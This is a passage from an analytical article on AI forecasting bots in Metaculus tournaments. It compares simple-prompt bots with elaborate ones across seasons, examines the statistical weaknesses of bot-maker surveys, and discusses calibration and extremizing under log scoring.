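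In the small test in *AIA Forecaster*, the system did better with search but no market price than with the price but no search. Good Judgment therefore goes too far in saying that nobody has explored whether the leading systems forecast independently of market prices. Copying is also less of a concern in the Metaculus results because the platform hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, although a bot may find a market price for a similar question elsewhere.

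### Elaborate bots and plain bots

Metaculus has barely changed the prompt for its own bots since 2024, so Metaculus's rankings of them show how a fairly simple procedure compares with what outside developers build.

| Season | Best plain bot's model | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | GPT-4o | 4th |
| Q4 2024 | o1-preview | 6th |
| Q1 2025 | o1 | 1st |
| Q2 2025 | o3 | 2nd of 96 |
| Fall 2025 | – | 14th of 134 |
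| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 18th of 173 |

Until mid-2025, few elaborate bots beat a good model with a simple prompt. Metaculus concludes that newer models make better use of complicated procedures. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament, runs several research services at once, takes screenshots of the pages that will settle a question, and combines repeated forecasts.

But the bots in this comparison also used different models. Metaculus' bots kept the same model all season, while outside developers could switch to newer ones. The ten highest-scoring survey respondents all used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. The best plain bot used GPT-5.1. Metaculus would have to run its simple prompt on the models the winners used to measure the value of the procedures alone.

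The surveys of bot makers give mixed evidence on how much a bot's design matters compared with its model. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, on the fall 2025 season, concluded that the design of a bot matters much more once everyone uses a leading model. In the spring survey, however, using GPT-5.4 was the best predictor of a bot's score, with a correlation of 0.42. The correlation was 0.20 for using any leading model and about zero for using one of Anthropic's Opus models.

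None of these correlations was significant after correction for 33 tests. *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* analyzed only 48 bots, so even a correlation of 0.42 has a corrected p-value of about 0.10, and a design choice would need a correlation of about 0.45 to be significant. The survey could therefore have missed design choices that matter a good deal.

Even a significant correlation would not show what effect a step has. Suppose averaging has no effect, skilled developers' bots score 15 points, and beginners' bots score 5. If 80% of the developers who use averaging are skilled, but only 20% of those who don't, the bots that use it will score a mean of 13 points and the others 7. A helpful step could also be correlated with low scores, for example if developers add averaging because their bots' answers are erratic.

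The sample is also a problem, because prizewinners had to answer the survey while other participants could choose whether to respond. In fall, 29 of the 39 respondents had won prizes. If many unsuccessful bots used a step and their makers did not reply, the survey would make that step look better than it is. Developers could avoid these problems by running two copies of a bot that differ in only one step, as Metaculus did in its eight tests of reasoning effort.

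### Bot makers' advice on overconfidence

In spring, 37 bot makers answered an open question about what others should learn from their experience, and Metaculus used AI to group the answers into themes. One theme was advice to use tactics that encourage calibration and avoid overconfidence. Another was that misreading a question's rules or overlooking an unusual case causes catastrophic misses. Metaculus cautions that few bot makers can run proper comparisons, so some of the advice probably rests on common misperceptions.

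A bot may misread a question's rules, so it should limit its confidence even when its evidence about the event is strong. If it misunderstands one question in 40 and gets half of those wrong, misreading alone gives it an error rate of 1.25%. Forecasts of 99% are then overconfident even if the bot never misjudges the news. As a safeguard, Murphy's agent can't submit a forecast below 2% or above 98%.

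The scoring may be one reason why bot makers give conflicting advice about extremizing and other statistical corrections. Under the log score, raising a forecast from 95% to 99% gains 4 points if the event happens and loses 161 if it doesn't. This improves the expected score only if such events happen more than 39 times in 40 (97.5%). If they really happen 95% of the time, extremizing is harmful, but a bot maker who checks 40 past forecasts still has a 13% chance of finding that every event happened and concluding that extremizing helps.
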